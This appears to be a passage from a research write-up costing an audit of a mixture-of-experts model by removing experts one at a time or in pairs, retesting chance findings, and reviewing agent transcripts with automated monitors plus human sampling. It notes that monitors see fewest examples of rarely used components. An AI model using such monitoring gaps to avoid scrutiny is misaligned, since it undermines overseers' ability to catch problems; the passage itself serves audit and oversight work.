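Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so it is a fair example of a model with thousands of components. The estimates below assume 1,000 test prompts, 400 tokens per prompt and reply combined, and a graphics processor that handles 10,000 tokens per second and rents for $3 per hour. The speed and price are round numbers, and the real values could easily be a few times higher or lower.

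| Experiment | Removals tested | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert alone | 6,144 | 68 | $200 |
| Each expert alone, with 5,000 tokens per prompt | 6,144 | 850 | $2,600 |
| Every pair among 60 shortlisted experts | 1,770 | 20 | $60 |
| Every pair of experts | 18.9 million | 210,000 | $630,000 |

An audit can afford to remove each expert individually without a shortlist, at least for a model of this size. The shortlist matters most for joint removals, because testing every pair is too expensive and testing every larger group is far more so. DeepSeek-R1 has about two and a half times as many experts and uses roughly 11 times as many parameters per token, so removing each of its experts individually would take nearly 2,000 hours and cost somewhat under $6,000. Long reasoning would multiply both figures.

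Chance findings are a bigger problem than computing time. With 6,144 tests at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 307 experts would appear to matter even if none did. An auditor can deal with this by using new prompts to retest the experts that appeared to matter. Retesting 60 experts on 5,000 prompts each would take just over three hours on the same assumptions. Neither round of testing would reliably catch an expert that matters on one prompt in 10,000, unless the auditor writes prompts for the situation where it matters.

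Testing agents takes more compute because each one may take many steps. Lu and colleagues report that leave-one-out, which removes one agent at a time, used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that test many combinations of agents. It would be a sensible default for teams of agents without obvious duplicates.

Reading the transcripts could be the most work. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 agent runs a week after their filters have removed most false alarms. At that pace, 15,000 sampled calls would take 300 weeks, even if each call took no longer to review than a whole run does now. Automated monitors would have to read the transcripts first, and people would mostly read what the monitors flag, plus a small random sample of the rest. That sample is needed to estimate how much the monitors miss, and it should include calls to rarely used components, because monitors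 have had the fewest examples of those to learn from.
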